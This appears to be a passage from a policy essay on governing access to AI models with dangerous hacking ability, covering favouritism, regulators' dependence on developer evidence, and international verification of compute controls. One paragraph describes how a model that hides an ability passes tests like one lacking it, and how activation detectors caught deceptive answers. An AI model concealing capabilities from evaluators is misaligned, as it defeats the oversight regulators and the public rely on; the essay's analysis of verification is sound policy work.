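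Favouritism is a serious worry because the government already had its own disputes and interests. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company objected on ethical grounds to uses of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Trump had also suggested that the government might take a stake in leading AI companies. The government would then share the developers' interest in selling access. A regulator that was independent of the White House and published its reasons would be more credible, though some political pressure would remain.

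Rules can also favour big companies unintentionally. Google could easily afford an audit that a small laboratory could not. Applying the duties only to models above a capability threshold would spare most small developers. A small developer whose model is as dangerous as Google's should still have to comply, although the government could pay for some of the testing. Foreign customers are harder to protect, because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. A government could agree to accept security checks by its allies, so that a Danish power company would not need Washington's approval.

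Restriction also gives a valuable ability only to approved organisations. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 organisations that first received GPT-5.6 Sol, so their competitors could not tell who had the advantage. The June executive order partly remedies this by directing agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute repairs. A hospital that receives a working repair benefits from the restricted model without having access to it. Repairs do less for a small security firm that wants to compete with an approved one, so approvals should still widen as open models catch up.

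Regulators also depend on companies for their evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compared what 21 laws, codes and other instruments expect developers to show with the access that outside testers normally get. In all seven cases it studied most closely, that access was too limited to check every claim. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but a model that hides an ability produces the same results as one that lacks it. Detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in one experiment, but they needed access that regulators' testers do not usually have.

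This objection is strongest against the claim that a hazardous ability is gone, or that no universal jailbreak exists. It is weaker against most claims about access controls, because an inspector can check records and try the service. For example, an inspector can check whether a fake applicant was approved without knowing what is happening inside the model. A dishonest developer could still falsify logs or give inspectors a better-protected version of the service. Protection for whistleblowers would help against falsified logs, and test accounts that look like ordinary customers would help against special treatment of inspectors.

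### Checking controls in another country

If the United States and China agreed to restrict models above a certain level of hacking ability, each would want to know whether the other's companies were applying the controls. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm both that a country used its declared computing as it claimed and that it has no large undeclared computing. They propose six mostly independent ways to do this: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

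For the first task, a chip's security features could in principle produce a signed record of the code it ran. A foreign inspector might then confirm that a restricted model was running with its classifiers switched on, without seeing the weights. Baker and colleagues warn that this approach has unsolved technical problems, including the use of chips from suppliers the inspector does not trust. A much simpler check is to open accounts and see which requests the service refuses.

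Customer verification would be harder to inspect because some of the approved users would be the country's own military and intelligence agencies, and no government is likely to give a rival a list of them. An agreement would probably have to cover only commercial customers. This would leave a large gap, since states are among the most capable attackers.

The second task is hardest when the violation is small. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect thousands of chips running for months, as in a secret training run or a service with many users. A stolen copy of a model might run on fewer than ten chips. Inspectors could not realistically rule out such a copy, so the agreement would have to rely on good security at the sites that hold the weights.

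The hardware is also years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Open models have recently trailed the leading models in hacking by months, so the meters would arrive too late to help a model resume now. They might be useful for biology if governments expect to restrict biological capabilities for a decade. Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers much sooner, but a customer can split its work among several providers or countries.

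Verification could expose trade secrets or give one country a way to switch off another's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Ansari adds that the devices only need to reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is how international nuclear inspectors work.

Two countries could agree not to let companies publish the weights of models above a threshold. This may be the most useful promise they could make and also the easiest to check, because any public violation would be visible within hours. China's draft licensing system might give its government a way to keep that promise. But nobody can recall published weights, so the countries would also need to test models together before release.
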